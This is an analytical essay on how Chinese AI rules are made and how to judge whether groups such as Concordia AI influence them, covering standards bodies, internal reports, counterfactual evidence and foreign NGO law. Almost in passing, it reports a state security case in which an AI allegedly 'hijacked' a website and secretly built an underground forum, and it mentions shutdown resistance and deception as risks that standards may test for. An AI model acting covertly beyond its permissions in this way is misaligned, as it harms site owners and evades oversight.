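# Assessing the influence of organizations that engage with Chinese AI policy

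## Who tries to shape Chinese AI policy, and what would count as influence?

China governs artificial intelligence through binding regulations, technical standards and voluntary industry commitments. Party and government bodies issue most of these texts, but they take advice from many sources. University institutes, research bodies attached to ministries, technology companies, independent safety groups and foreign think tanks have ideas about what the rules should contain, and some of them exist largely to promote those ideas. Outsiders can seldom tell whether these groups influence the rules, because officials do most of the drafting in private.

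An organization has influenced a policy if the policy's content, timing or enforcement would have been different without that organization. Access, meaning contact with officials or a place in official settings, is weaker than influence and may not lead to it. Most of what outsiders can observe is access.

The bodies that these organizations try to reach are mainly the following:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted most of the country's early AI rules.
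- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry.
- TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes AI safety standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium under MIIT's guidance, gathers best practices and voluntary commitments from companies.
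- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the yearly plan for new legislation.
- The National People's Congress, the legislature, would have to consider any general AI law.

### The organizations

Independent groups are rare. The best known is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Most of the field is inside larger institutions. Concordia counted 28 key safety research groups in July 2026, and 20 of them were at universities, according to *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nick Corvino, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the funding for independent safety researchers as "basically no money". The available donation figures don't separate out AI safety, so they can't be used to check his claim.

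Two institutes at Tsinghua University in Beijing work on AI policy. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) does policy research under Xue Lan, with Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as honorary chair. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) shares many of its staff and runs an AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, and counts both him and Fu among the "policy entrepreneurs" behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and at the China University of Political Science and Law have also led separate drafts of a national AI law, although *China's Strategy for Global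 AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) found that the law had become a lower priority than economic problems.

Research bodies with formal state ties are closer still to the drafters. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside MIIT that tests AI models and manages the AIIA. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of an AI safety institute, judged that this role likely gives CAICT a high degree of influence over the industry. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, builds and evaluates models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026, and a CAICT official is one of the vice-chairs. "Influence" is an awkward word for such bodies. When MIIT adopts an idea from CAICT, it is taking advice from its own staff, and it is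 not obvious what MIIT would look like without CAICT.

Companies can try to shape policy through in-house research and technical standards. Tencent Research Institute, the policy research arm of the company that owns WeChat, publishes on AI law and ethics. Employees of Ant Group, the payments firm, wrote most of a 2024 international standard on testing the security of language models. Companies' commercial motives differ. A model developer may want lighter obligations, while firms that sell safety testing, such as RealAI, hope the market for it will grow, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (2026).

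Foreign organizations mostly work through meetings. Brookings and Tsinghua have produced a bilateral glossary of AI terms, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together to sign joint statements. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) treats both as parts of one cooperative network, with Concordia as a bridge. Many of these meetings are Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials on matters of state. China's law on overseas NGOs requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office or file its temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, so a foreign group's project in China is often a Chinese institution's project as well.

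That makes credit hard to divide even before anyone looks at a policy text. In early 2026, Concordia, I-AIIG, CISS, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups co-hosted a Track II workshop on AI-driven crises, held alongside the Munich Security Conference. If a proposal from the workshop appeared in a Chinese emergency plan, all six organizations could plausibly claim credit for it.

### Concordia AI

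Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, has worked with both Chinese and Western organizations on AI. In *Chinese AI*, a late 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that he started in AI at Tsinghua, held a policy affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, and was an outside adviser to OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models. Back in Beijing, he helped a state-backed institute write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and he founded Concordia at about that time.

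He said its mission was to advance global AI safety and governance, and sorted its work into three pillars: standards and policy, helping AI companies with their safety practices, and international dialogue. The group has been active in all three. In 2025 it wrote a framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. In July 2026, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, it published its yearly survey of the field, held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and launched a new version of a public platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. In October a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which cites a Politico report.

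Concordia's fullest statement about its funding is in the latest edition of its yearly survey that we cite, Zhou, Ng and Tse's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia there called itself independent, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group", and disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It gave no names or amounts, and said the consulting was unrelated to the survey. The disclosure is to Concordia's credit. It also matters because much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety policy comes from Concordia, which also advises on that policy. Its surveys are careful, but outsiders judging Concordia's influence will often be relying on its own account of events.

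Concordia's accounts of its own influence vary in strength. In the interview, Tse said that "we drive the development of AI safety standards and policy" by taking part in national standards committees and giving expert consultations to government bodies. That is a claim to influence, but the activities he cited are forms of access. The 2024 survey is more modest, listing "advising on policy" beside hosting forums, organizing lectures, and a post as deputy chief expert on an AIIA safety committee. In spring 2026, *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, covered TC260's new working group at length, but as an analyst would, guessing at what the group might publish first. The issue closes with a list of Concordia's recent work: the Munich workshop, conference panels, press citations, and new hires. The list does not include any Chinese rule or standard as an achievement.

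### From activity to effect

Words like "advising" and "driving" cover several things, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose a small research group in Beijing wants every developer to test, before release, whether its model resists being switched off, and to file the result with the CAC.

Activity is whatever a group can do by itself, such as publishing a paper in Chinese or holding a workshop. A group could do this for ten years without any official noticing.

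Access starts when people involved in policy listen to a group. A CAICT researcher attends the workshop, and two months later TC260 asks the group to comment on a draft standard at a closed meeting. The group makes its case for ten minutes, but the drafters don't change the draft. The group can still truthfully say on its website that it advises on national AI standards.

Uptake means someone in the policy world starts using the idea. Suppose one drafter was persuaded after all. The next spring, a CAICT report recommends shutdown tests, and a vice minister brings them up in a speech. Neither mentions the group. Many ideas get no further than this, with officials talking about them but no document requiring them.

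The next kind of influence is on a text. TC260 puts the test into a draft, and the companies reply that nobody knows how to run such a test reliably. The final standard includes a clause that developers should "pay attention to" shutdown resistance, but drops the filing with the CAC. If the clause is there because of the group, the group has changed the text, but by much less than it asked for.

Real Chinese standards have moved unevenly too. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by one of Concordia's managers, describes a TC260 document from February 2024 which suggested that AI providers watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard with more authority, but the first draft, in May, did not specify those risks. In September it published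 its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses such risks at length. An advocate for addressing these risks would have counted February and September as successes and May as a defeat.

The last stage is an effect on developers' conduct, which may not follow even when the text is good. Developers might run the shutdown test and fix what they find, or they might just pay someone to write it up. Under the existing CAC rules, a company that launches a public generative AI service has to file a safety assessment of more than a hundred pages, and ChinaTalk found online vendors who would prepare the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). A new clause could do no more than add a page to that filing. The regulator might not object, since CAC enforcement rarely addresses misuse for weapons or misaligned models, and poor scores by leading Chinese companies on such tests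 have drawn little response. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) similarly found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too.

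An idea need not pass through the stages in order. An official can read a paper without meeting the people who wrote it, which is uptake without access. Concordia's framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory is addressed directly to developers. If a company changed its testing because of the framework, that would be a direct effect on conduct, not an influence on policy.

Sorting public claims by stage also quickly shows how much they amount to. ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly on British, Canadian and American lawmakers, lists briefings for more than 200 parliamentarians (access) in its *2025 Impact report*, and takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament (uptake). The Gradient Institute in Australia goes a stage further, to texts, and says it shaped 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. Apart from that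 one verb, Concordia's statements about China claim only access.

### The counterfactual

How far an idea got doesn't show who got it there. Suppose that the shutdown test survives in full and developers obey it. The group has influence only if things would have gone differently without it. TC260's engineers may have planned such a test all along, or found it in a foreign standard. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, which is called the counterfactual.

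Events are a common rival explanation for a policy change that seems to show an organization's influence. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as an agent on a user's behalf, spread rapidly through China. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning on February 5. The national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security a week later. TC260 drafted a guide to using the program safely, and on April 4 it put agent safety on its list of priorities for the year. If the invented group had published a call for agent safety standards in January, it would have seemed to influence TC260's decision, but the spread of OpenClaw would very likely have produced the same result without the group.

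The group might still reply that it influenced the content of the response, even though OpenClaw determined the timing. *AI Safety in China #26* notes that China was already drafting standards for agents before the scare, and that 13 companies had signed AIIA commitments on agent safety in early February. Officials in a hurry tend to use material that already exists, so an organization that had helped prepare such material could have shaped what the response contained. An assessment therefore has to consider content and timing separately, and the answers may differ.

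Another difficulty arises when several groups advocate the same policy. Within about a month in spring 2026, both teams of legal scholars, which share some members, published articles calling for legal safeguards against extreme risks from advanced AI. If a national AI law ever includes such safeguards, removing either team might have changed nothing, because the other was making the same case, while removing both might have changed a lot. Assessing each team separately would then suggest that neither had any influence, so it seems more sensible to credit them jointly.

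Organizations can also influence a policy by getting something removed from it. If a company persuades a regulator to drop a proposed testing requirement, the published version will contain no sign of this. Any method that starts from the text of the final document will tend to miss such influence, and so will probably understate the influence of companies relative to that of safety groups.

### A test for any trace

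Nobody can observe what would have happened without a group's involvement, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence such as a borrowed phrase, an invitation, or suggestive timing. Any of these may look impressive, but it is weak evidence if it would have appeared without the group changing anything.

The test can be put as a ratio, which gives the trace's diagnostic value:

P(trace | the group had influence) ÷ P(trace | the group had none)

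A ratio of 1 means that the trace is not evidence either way, and the further the ratio is above 1, the more the trace supports influence. In the invented case, TC260 asked the group for comments. Perhaps 90% of groups that changed a standard would have received such a request, but so would 60% of comparable groups that changed nothing, since committees consult widely. The ratio is therefore 1.5, and somebody who had given the group a 10% chance of having influenced the standard should raise that to about 14%. If the draft instead repeated an odd numerical threshold from the group's paper, including an arithmetic error, the evidence would be stronger. Only 20% of influential groups might leave so clear a mark, but perhaps only 1% of the others would. The ratio would then be 20, and the 10% chance would rise to about 69%.

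These numbers are made up, and their exact values matter less than the habit of asking for both. People who assess an organization usually ask only for the top one, by checking whether the evidence is what they would expect if the organization had influence. An invitation passes that test easily. A missing trace can also mean very little. If 80% of influential groups leave no copied threshold, failing to find one should lower the estimate only from 10% to about 8%.

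Some of the more striking facts about Concordia do poorly on this test. It publishes safety scores for 47 frontier models, including Chinese ones, from Beijing in two languages. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) observed that it does so "without apparent difficulty". This is good evidence that the authorities tolerate the work, but they might do so because they value Concordia's advice or because the scores don't oblige anyone to do anything. The briefing at OpenAI shows access in San Francisco, but it is little evidence of influence on drafters in Beijing. Concordia's list of achievements doesn't include any Chinese rule, but even this is almost uninformative, because a group with no influence would have nothing to list and a very influential group might have good reason to keep quiet.

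## How are China's AI rules made, and which steps can outsiders see?

A group can leave a public trace only at steps where somebody publishes something, so anyone weighing a trace, or the lack of one, needs to know which steps those are. The CAC's regulations are a good place to start because Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has studied the origins of several of them. He starts with the finished text and follows its terms and requirements back through state media, academic writing and conversations with people who advised the drafters.

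Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- Real-world roots are the events and conditions that create a demand for rules and limit what the rules may cost. In 2023 the event was the success of ChatGPT.
- Xi Jinping's outlook and party ideology shape whether officials see the event as a problem, and what kind of problem.
- The "world of ideas" is where scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue about what to do.
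- The party and state bureaucracies write the text.

Ideas can move back and forth between these layers, and the process is often improvised. Xi sets broad goals, and no official will knowingly contradict him, but Sheehan saw little sign that Xi had intervened in the details of AI rules. Most of the activity has been in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies. Outside organizations mostly work in the world of ideas, where people publish a lot, but officials make the decisions in the bureaucracies, where they publish much less. This makes it fairly easy to find out what a group proposed but hard to find out whether anyone acted on it.

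### One regulation, stage by stage

The CAC's first major AI regulation covered recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what appears in a user's feed. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) followed the regulation from the first complaints to the final text.

The concern arose in public, and this stage leaves a good record because the party uses state media to signal its priorities. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that his news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon replied in an editorial that algorithms made such editors more necessary. It ran three more critical articles on consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation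 algorithms and deepfakes on a long list of matters that needed new rules. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them onto the list, but how it did so is not public.

By then the CAC had been consulting experts for almost two years. In early 2019 it had asked the AIIA, the industry alliance, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted a pledge for companies to sign, and wrote technical requirements that the AIIA turned into a certification. The committee publicized little of this, and Sheehan's account of its first year relies on a slide deck that appeared on the AIIA's website in 2020.

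The CAC knows a lot about controlling online content but has less expertise in the law and engineering of AI, so it also consults widely on the regulations themselves. It may consult more than a hundred experts about a single regulation, through informal conversations, workshops or commissioned reports. Most offer ideas or feedback, but the CAC asks a few to draft parts of the text. It sometimes sets up a formal drafting group of experts (专班). It does not always publish the members' names, although some scholars advertise their own roles.

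One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus then leads the drafting. The published regulation does not name the bureau, so Sheehan infers it from the office listed to receive public comments. The rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media) appear to have come from the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, and the 2023 draft on generative AI from the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. It helps to know which bureau is in charge because its head may bring a personal network of experts, and may prefer lawyers to engineers or the reverse. A group with good contacts in one bureau could therefore have had a say in 2021 but not in 2023.

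The lead bureau sends its draft to the CAC's other bureaus, and then to other ministries and agencies. Outsiders see neither these drafts nor the replies. After both rounds, the CAC publishes a draft and invites comments from experts, companies and ordinary citizens. By the time it published the draft recommendation rules on August 27, 2021, much of their content was already in place.

One example is a clause protecting workers whose pay and schedules are set by algorithms, which has no obvious connection to the CAC's usual concerns. The clause was already in the August draft, so we can't learn where it came from by comparing the draft with the final text. Sheehan traced it to a September 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery riders, which drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Advisers involved in the drafting told him that this was why the clause was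 included. The public record also suggested this link, since the State Council had called for fairer delivery algorithms in the July before the draft, but the advisers' testimony makes the evidence much stronger.

After the public comments, the ministries review a revised version, again in private. The CAC and its co-signatories then issue the final text, which they did for the recommendation rules on December 31, 2021. Outsiders can now compare the draft with the final version. The CAC issued the draft alone, but MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation co-signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition or monopolistic practices. The market regulator is China's top antitrust authority and was then running a campaign against the big internet platforms, so Sheehan thinks it most likely asked for the ban.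 I think that inference is strong, though no published document records the request.

Comparing the draft with the final text can also test claims of credit. If a group says that its public comments got a clause added, but the clause was already in the published draft, the claim is wrong. A new co-signatory can hint at which way the bargaining went, because Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that the CAC tends to favor stricter control of AI, while MIIT and the science ministry lean towards looser rules. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the order of the names matters too. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the generative AI regulation second, ahead of five other bodies, and they read this as a sign of its growing weight in AI policy.

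Officials can also change how a rule works after its publication without amending its text. All three regulations rely on a registry in which companies file information about their algorithms. The 2023 generative AI regulation left the filing procedure as it was, but Sheehan found that officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, which turned the filing requirement into something close to a license. At first, companies and regulators worked out in private what "safe enough" meant, and a draft standard with specific tests followed only in October 2023. An organization that advised either side in those months could have affected enforcement without changing the regulation's text.

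### Reports written for leaders

Advice can also reach leaders through internal reference reports, or *neican* (内参), which scholars, think tanks and journalists write for officials only. In an account included in The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, political scientist Wang Shaoguang says these reports go directly to decision-makers instead of up through the hierarchy. A leader who wants something done about a report writes a comment on it, known as a *pishi* (批示).

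*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022) is the best description of the current system. It draws on interviews with six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators. The sample is small and was recruited through personal connections, and the interviews were not about AI, but few people get to ask such questions. A typical report is 6,000 words or less and sets out a problem, a solution and who should act. Local party offices and the Xinhua news agency pass reports up to the General Office of the party's Central Committee, which selects some and edits them for internal journals that go to the top leaders. The party classifies the whole process, including what the leaders write. In exchange for this secrecy, it tolerates franker criticism than it would in published work.

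Before the early 2010s, few academics outside government had access to this channel. Since the early 1990s, the General Office had ranked local party offices by the reports they contributed, but the ranking was largely symbolic. In the 2010s it began to carry political weight, and local offices sought reports from professors. Yinchuan, a regional capital, required every city department to submit at least 20 pieces of information a month. A department earned 5 points when the city's party office accepted a piece, 25 when the General Office did, and 30 when a central leader commented on it.

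Academics can earn money and professional credit by taking part. Some institutions pay them up to 100,000 yuan, about a year's salary for a Chinese academic in 2018, if a member of the Politburo Standing Committee comments on their work. Some universities and think tanks treat a comment from a provincial leader or above as equal to an article in a core journal, according to China Media Project's *Written Comment*.

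With rewards like these, the number of advisory reports that Chinese universities submitted to government agencies grew quickly, from 8,166 in 2011 to 25,805 in 2019, across all subjects. Agencies accepted 11,539 of the 2019 reports, or about 45%, so acceptance is weak evidence of influence. Even if reports that changed a policy were rare and agencies accepted all of them, acceptance would multiply the odds that a report had changed a policy by only about 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2.

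A leader's comment is much rarer. One official told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the "core leader" comments on a few hundred. A comment may not lead to anything. One scholar received comments on two reports. The first comment told a named official to have a department deal with the problem, and ministries quickly began an investigation. The second asked for the report to go to the relevant departments "to study", and had little effect. Each would count as one comment in the scholar's performance review.

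The counts can also be too low. 中国社会科学评价研究院's *AMI智库入库申报书* (2025) is an application form for a think tank database run by an evaluation institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. One question is what stops think tanks from counting advisory work towards promotions and performance reviews. The possible answers include being unable to get proof of a leader's comment, or proof that an internal journal used a report. Applicants must also leave out secret information and documents not meant for release. The institute evidently expected these problems, but the form doesn't show how common they are.

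A think tank's count of comments is therefore a fair sign that leaders read its work, which is a form of access, but it can't show what they did next. Comparing two think tanks by their counts is even riskier, because one may keep better records.

### What the missing records do to an assessment

The generative AI regulation shows how a partial record can mislead. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version in July was much softer and reflected many of the scholars' suggestions, as Singer and Sheehan describe.

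Only the scholars' advocacy left signed and dated proposals, so someone working only from published texts would credit the scholars with softening the draft. They may deserve the credit, but the companies wanted much the same thing and had more to offer a government worried about growth. Officials might also have softened the draft with less prompting from anyone, because the economy was weak and China had just discovered that it was behind in AI.

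The origin of the algorithm registry is even less clear, and Sheehan leaves the question open. The earliest public call for one that Sheehan found came from a legal scholar, Liu Deliang, at a forum in 2016. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The Chinese state has also long kept many kinds of registries, and the CAC added one for blockchain services in 2019. Someone searching published documents would credit Liu, while someone who had been in the consultations might credit New York's example. The CAC might well have built a registry without either of them.

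Some invented numbers show how large the bias could be. Suppose that 40 groups and agencies give advice on a regulation, and 10 of them change something in it. The effective ones mostly work in private, so only 20% of them leave a public trace, while 60% of the others do because they are good at publishing. Outsiders would then see 20 contributors, of whom 2 (10%) had any effect, and miss another 20, of whom 8 (40%) did.

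The bias could also run the other way, if success brings invitations and publicity. Nobody knows the real rates. But assessing only the visible contributors amounts to assuming that the hidden ones did nothing, which is very unlikely when they include every ministry that commented on the draft.

Academic researchers face the same problem. Tsai's *Reshaping the State* (2026) concentrates on the party's formal institutions partly because information about its inner workings is hard to get. For *府际结构下领导注意力的议题分配与优先* (2020), 陶 and 初 built a database of leaders' comments to study which issues get their attention, but they could include only comments that had become public, which may not resemble the rest. Failed proposals are even harder to study because party leaders debate policy wording internally and publish what has reached at least an ostensible consensus, according to RAND's *Political Discourse,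 Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*.

### Access since 2023

Access to people has probably narrowed, though the evidence is indirect. Singer and Sheehan report that the authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States, and that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek have reportedly handed in their passports. These limits apply to people who build models, and the law professors who advise the CAC may be freer to talk. MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises* describes tighter political supervision of think tanks and less and less room for critical debate. It presents this as a trend under Xi, not a change that began in 2023.

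The evidence on documents is thinner. Regulators have kept publishing finished rules, including the CAC's measures on labeling AI-generated content in March 2025. TC260 issued its 2024 safety framework in English, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek call uncommon for that body. But finished rules were always easier to get than testimony like that of the advisers who explained the delivery-worker clause. If fewer such people are willing to talk, outsiders will have to rely more on published texts.

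## Why do organizations and officials avoid claiming credit?

People involved in drafting could tell outsiders much of what the documents leave out, and a few do, like the scholars who advertise their places in the CAC's drafting groups. Most have reasons to keep quiet, and stronger ones when the advice has a foreign connection. Suppose a British foundation pays for research on testing AI agents, a Beijing group does the research, a law professor takes it to a regulator, and an official puts it into a draft. If the foundation announces that it has changed Chinese policy, the announcement can hurt all four parties.

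### What the law on overseas NGOs requires

The foundation's problem is mainly legal. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was the main drafter of China's law on overseas NGOs, and the legislature's standing committee passed it in April 2016 with one vote against, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* says the government sees foreign NGOs more as a security issue than a civil society issue. The law took effect in January 2017 and covers think tanks as well as foundations.

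To register a representative office, a foreign group needs an officially approved Chinese sponsor and police consent. For a temporary activity, which can last up to a year, the Chinese partner must file paperwork at least 15 days ahead. Either way, the police learn a lot about the group's work and funding. Under the law's official English text, an office must show its sources of funding when it registers, submit a plan of its projects and spending every year, and publish an annual report on an official website. For a temporary activity, the partner must submit its agreement with the foreign group and details of the funding.

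Article 5 matters most for claims of credit. It forbids overseas NGOs to engage in or finance "political activities", a term the law does not define. Commenting on a draft standard at the committee's invitation is probably safe. But a group that boasts of having changed a regulation is describing its work much as a hostile official would when accusing it of political activities. The police can detain those responsible for such activities for up to 15 days, and the ministry can put the group on an "unwelcome list", which bars it from working on the mainland again. In serious cases, Chinese people who knowingly work for a foreign group that has neither registered nor filed can be detained for up to 10 days.

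Under Article 53, exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, academic organizations and institutes of science and engineering follow other state rules instead, although Article 5 still applies. A university institute that works with Tsinghua may therefore be exempt from filings that a think tank would have to make for the same work.

Groups that do register face a further risk from their paperwork. A group might tell the police that its work is academic exchange and tell its donors that it is changing AI regulation. If a report to donors leaked, the police could decide that the group had registered with false information, which the law also punishes.

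### How the authorities treat different groups

The authorities don't treat all foreign groups alike. Ye and Heiss (2024), in *Enforcing Boundaries*, studied all 593 representative offices that foreign NGOs registered between 2017 and 2021. They took each group's field, registration date and the number of provinces where it may work from the police ministry's records. They used the number of provinces as a rough measure of how much freedom the authorities allow a group.

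Trade bodies and industry associations had 301 of the offices (51%), and charity and humanitarian groups had 74 (12%). No human rights group had registered. About 40% of the offices could work nationwide, and about 30% could work in only one province. Ye and Heiss used a regression model to predict the average number of provinces where groups in each field could work, holding the groups' other characteristics constant. The predictions were 25–31 provinces for arts and culture groups, 6–15 for education groups, and 15–25 for the other fields. They attribute the low figure for education to official fears of Western influence. That is plausible, but education groups may also want to work in fewer places, and the model accounts for this only where a group's registration shows a local focus.

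They also compared two environmental groups that had both been in Beijing since around 2000. The Nature Conservancy, which calls its approach "non-confrontational", registered in May 2017 under the sponsorship of the national forestry administration, with permission to work in 27 provinces. Greenpeace, which exposes polluters and says that its work "brings change", has no registered office and had instead filed 67 temporary activities, more than ten a year. This difference fits the idea that the authorities give confrontational groups less room. But the Nature Conservancy also had better official connections, and Greenpeace's protests probably hurt it more than any claim of credit did.

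The study leaves out groups that left China, never applied, or work only through temporary activities, which probably includes most foreign AI safety groups. It is also an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' notes to each other and makes two opposite predictions about the effect of early registration, so its counts are more dependable than its explanations.

Registration may have become easier since. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) counted 728 foreign NGO offices in March 2026, and the 62 that opened in 2025 were the most in five years. Since January 2026, the authorities in Lin-gang, a special economic area in Shanghai, have been able to sponsor technology groups themselves. Elsewhere, possible sponsors still hesitate, partly because they fear liability for what a foreign group does, so a group that has found a sponsor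 has good reason not to embarrass it.

### Partners, experts and officials

The Beijing group has more to lose than the foundation, which can work in another country. *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* (Holbig and Lang, 2021), based on interviews and fieldwork between 2016 and 2020, reports that some Chinese organizations cut back or ended their work with foreign partners before the law took effect because they feared looking complicit. The police then proved more accommodating than expected. According to ICNL, which tracks civil society law, China's registered social organizations must also report international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations and joint work. Those rules may not apply to Concordia, a social enterprise, but they do apply to some of its potential partners.

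The professor who passed on the advice worries mainly about newer security rules. In 2023 China revised its counter-espionage law and raided several foreign businesses. State television accused the firms of leaking secrets, and Fox News reported that some of their Chinese staff were accused of arranging interviews in which people might reveal sensitive information to foreigners. Arranging conversations between Chinese experts and foreigners is also a large part of dialogue organizers' work. K2 Integrity's *Revisions to China's Counterespionage Law and Accompanying Raids on Foreign Businesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that restrictions on foreign access to Chinese databases came partly from officials' alarm at how American think tanks were using open sources.

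China's revised state secrets law took effect in May 2024. NBC Chicago reported that it covers information whose leak "might harm" China's interests in politics, the economy, technology and other fields. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that this ambiguity gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute. The revision also protects unclassified "work secrets", according to Asia Times (2024). An unpublished draft of an AI standard could plausibly count as one, and the party already classifies leaders' comments on internal reports. The best evidence that a professor's advice worked may therefore be illegal to share.

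Travel has become riskier too. Since September 15, 2026, the authorities have been able to stop people from leaving China if they suspect them of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Two weeks later, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval to travel abroad. These measures target people with valuable technical knowledge, so they seem more likely to affect a computer scientist who advises regulators than a law professor.

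There is little direct evidence of why officials avoid claiming credit, because they seldom discuss where their ideas came from, but the incentives are fairly clear. Other ministries review a draft before it is published, and an official who credits a foreign-funded source gives them an easy reason to object. The attitude of the security services is a further deterrent. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026), he began with hostile forces using fake audio and video to stir up unrest. A CAC official who had just read that would probably not want to credit a British foundation.

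### Beijing's reaction to calls for a slowdown

Beijing can respond with hostility to an idea publicly tied to a foreigner, as it did that same month. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On September 13 the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On September 14 a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

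Yet on September 17 the Ministry of State Security publicized its own alarming case, in which AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", as 中新网 reported in *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). A week later, on a state visit to Washington, Xi called for keeping AI under human control. The American side was also inconsistent. President Trump rejected guardrails in public while the two governments quietly discussed them, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

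Beijing evidently did not object to all talk of AI getting out of control. It may have objected to the chip restrictions, or to a foreign company telling China what to do. On the restrictions, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was also limiting China's computing power. Because the essay combined the two, the reaction to it doesn't show which one Beijing objected to. A foreign proposal for a slowdown without chip restrictions would be a better test.

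In either case, an adviser in Beijing who wanted stricter controls on AI agents that month would have done better to cite Chen or Xi than Amodei, even if Amodei's essay had given them the idea. Chinese advisers may therefore cite the sources that are acceptable rather than the ones that influenced them.

### Suspicion outside China

Concordia faces suspicion in the United States as well. Besides visiting OpenAI on its trip in the autumn of 2026, it met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted, according to Maxwell. On November 18, the day Politico published its story about the visit, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Two Republican members of Congress, Andrew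 Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had reportedly opened an investigation into such use, and the United States and nine allies had just signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China.

None of those measures targets safety groups, and Maxwell reports no accusation against Concordia. But in September three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. After that, a Chinese delegation at OpenAI's headquarters is likely to attract political attention, whatever it came to discuss.

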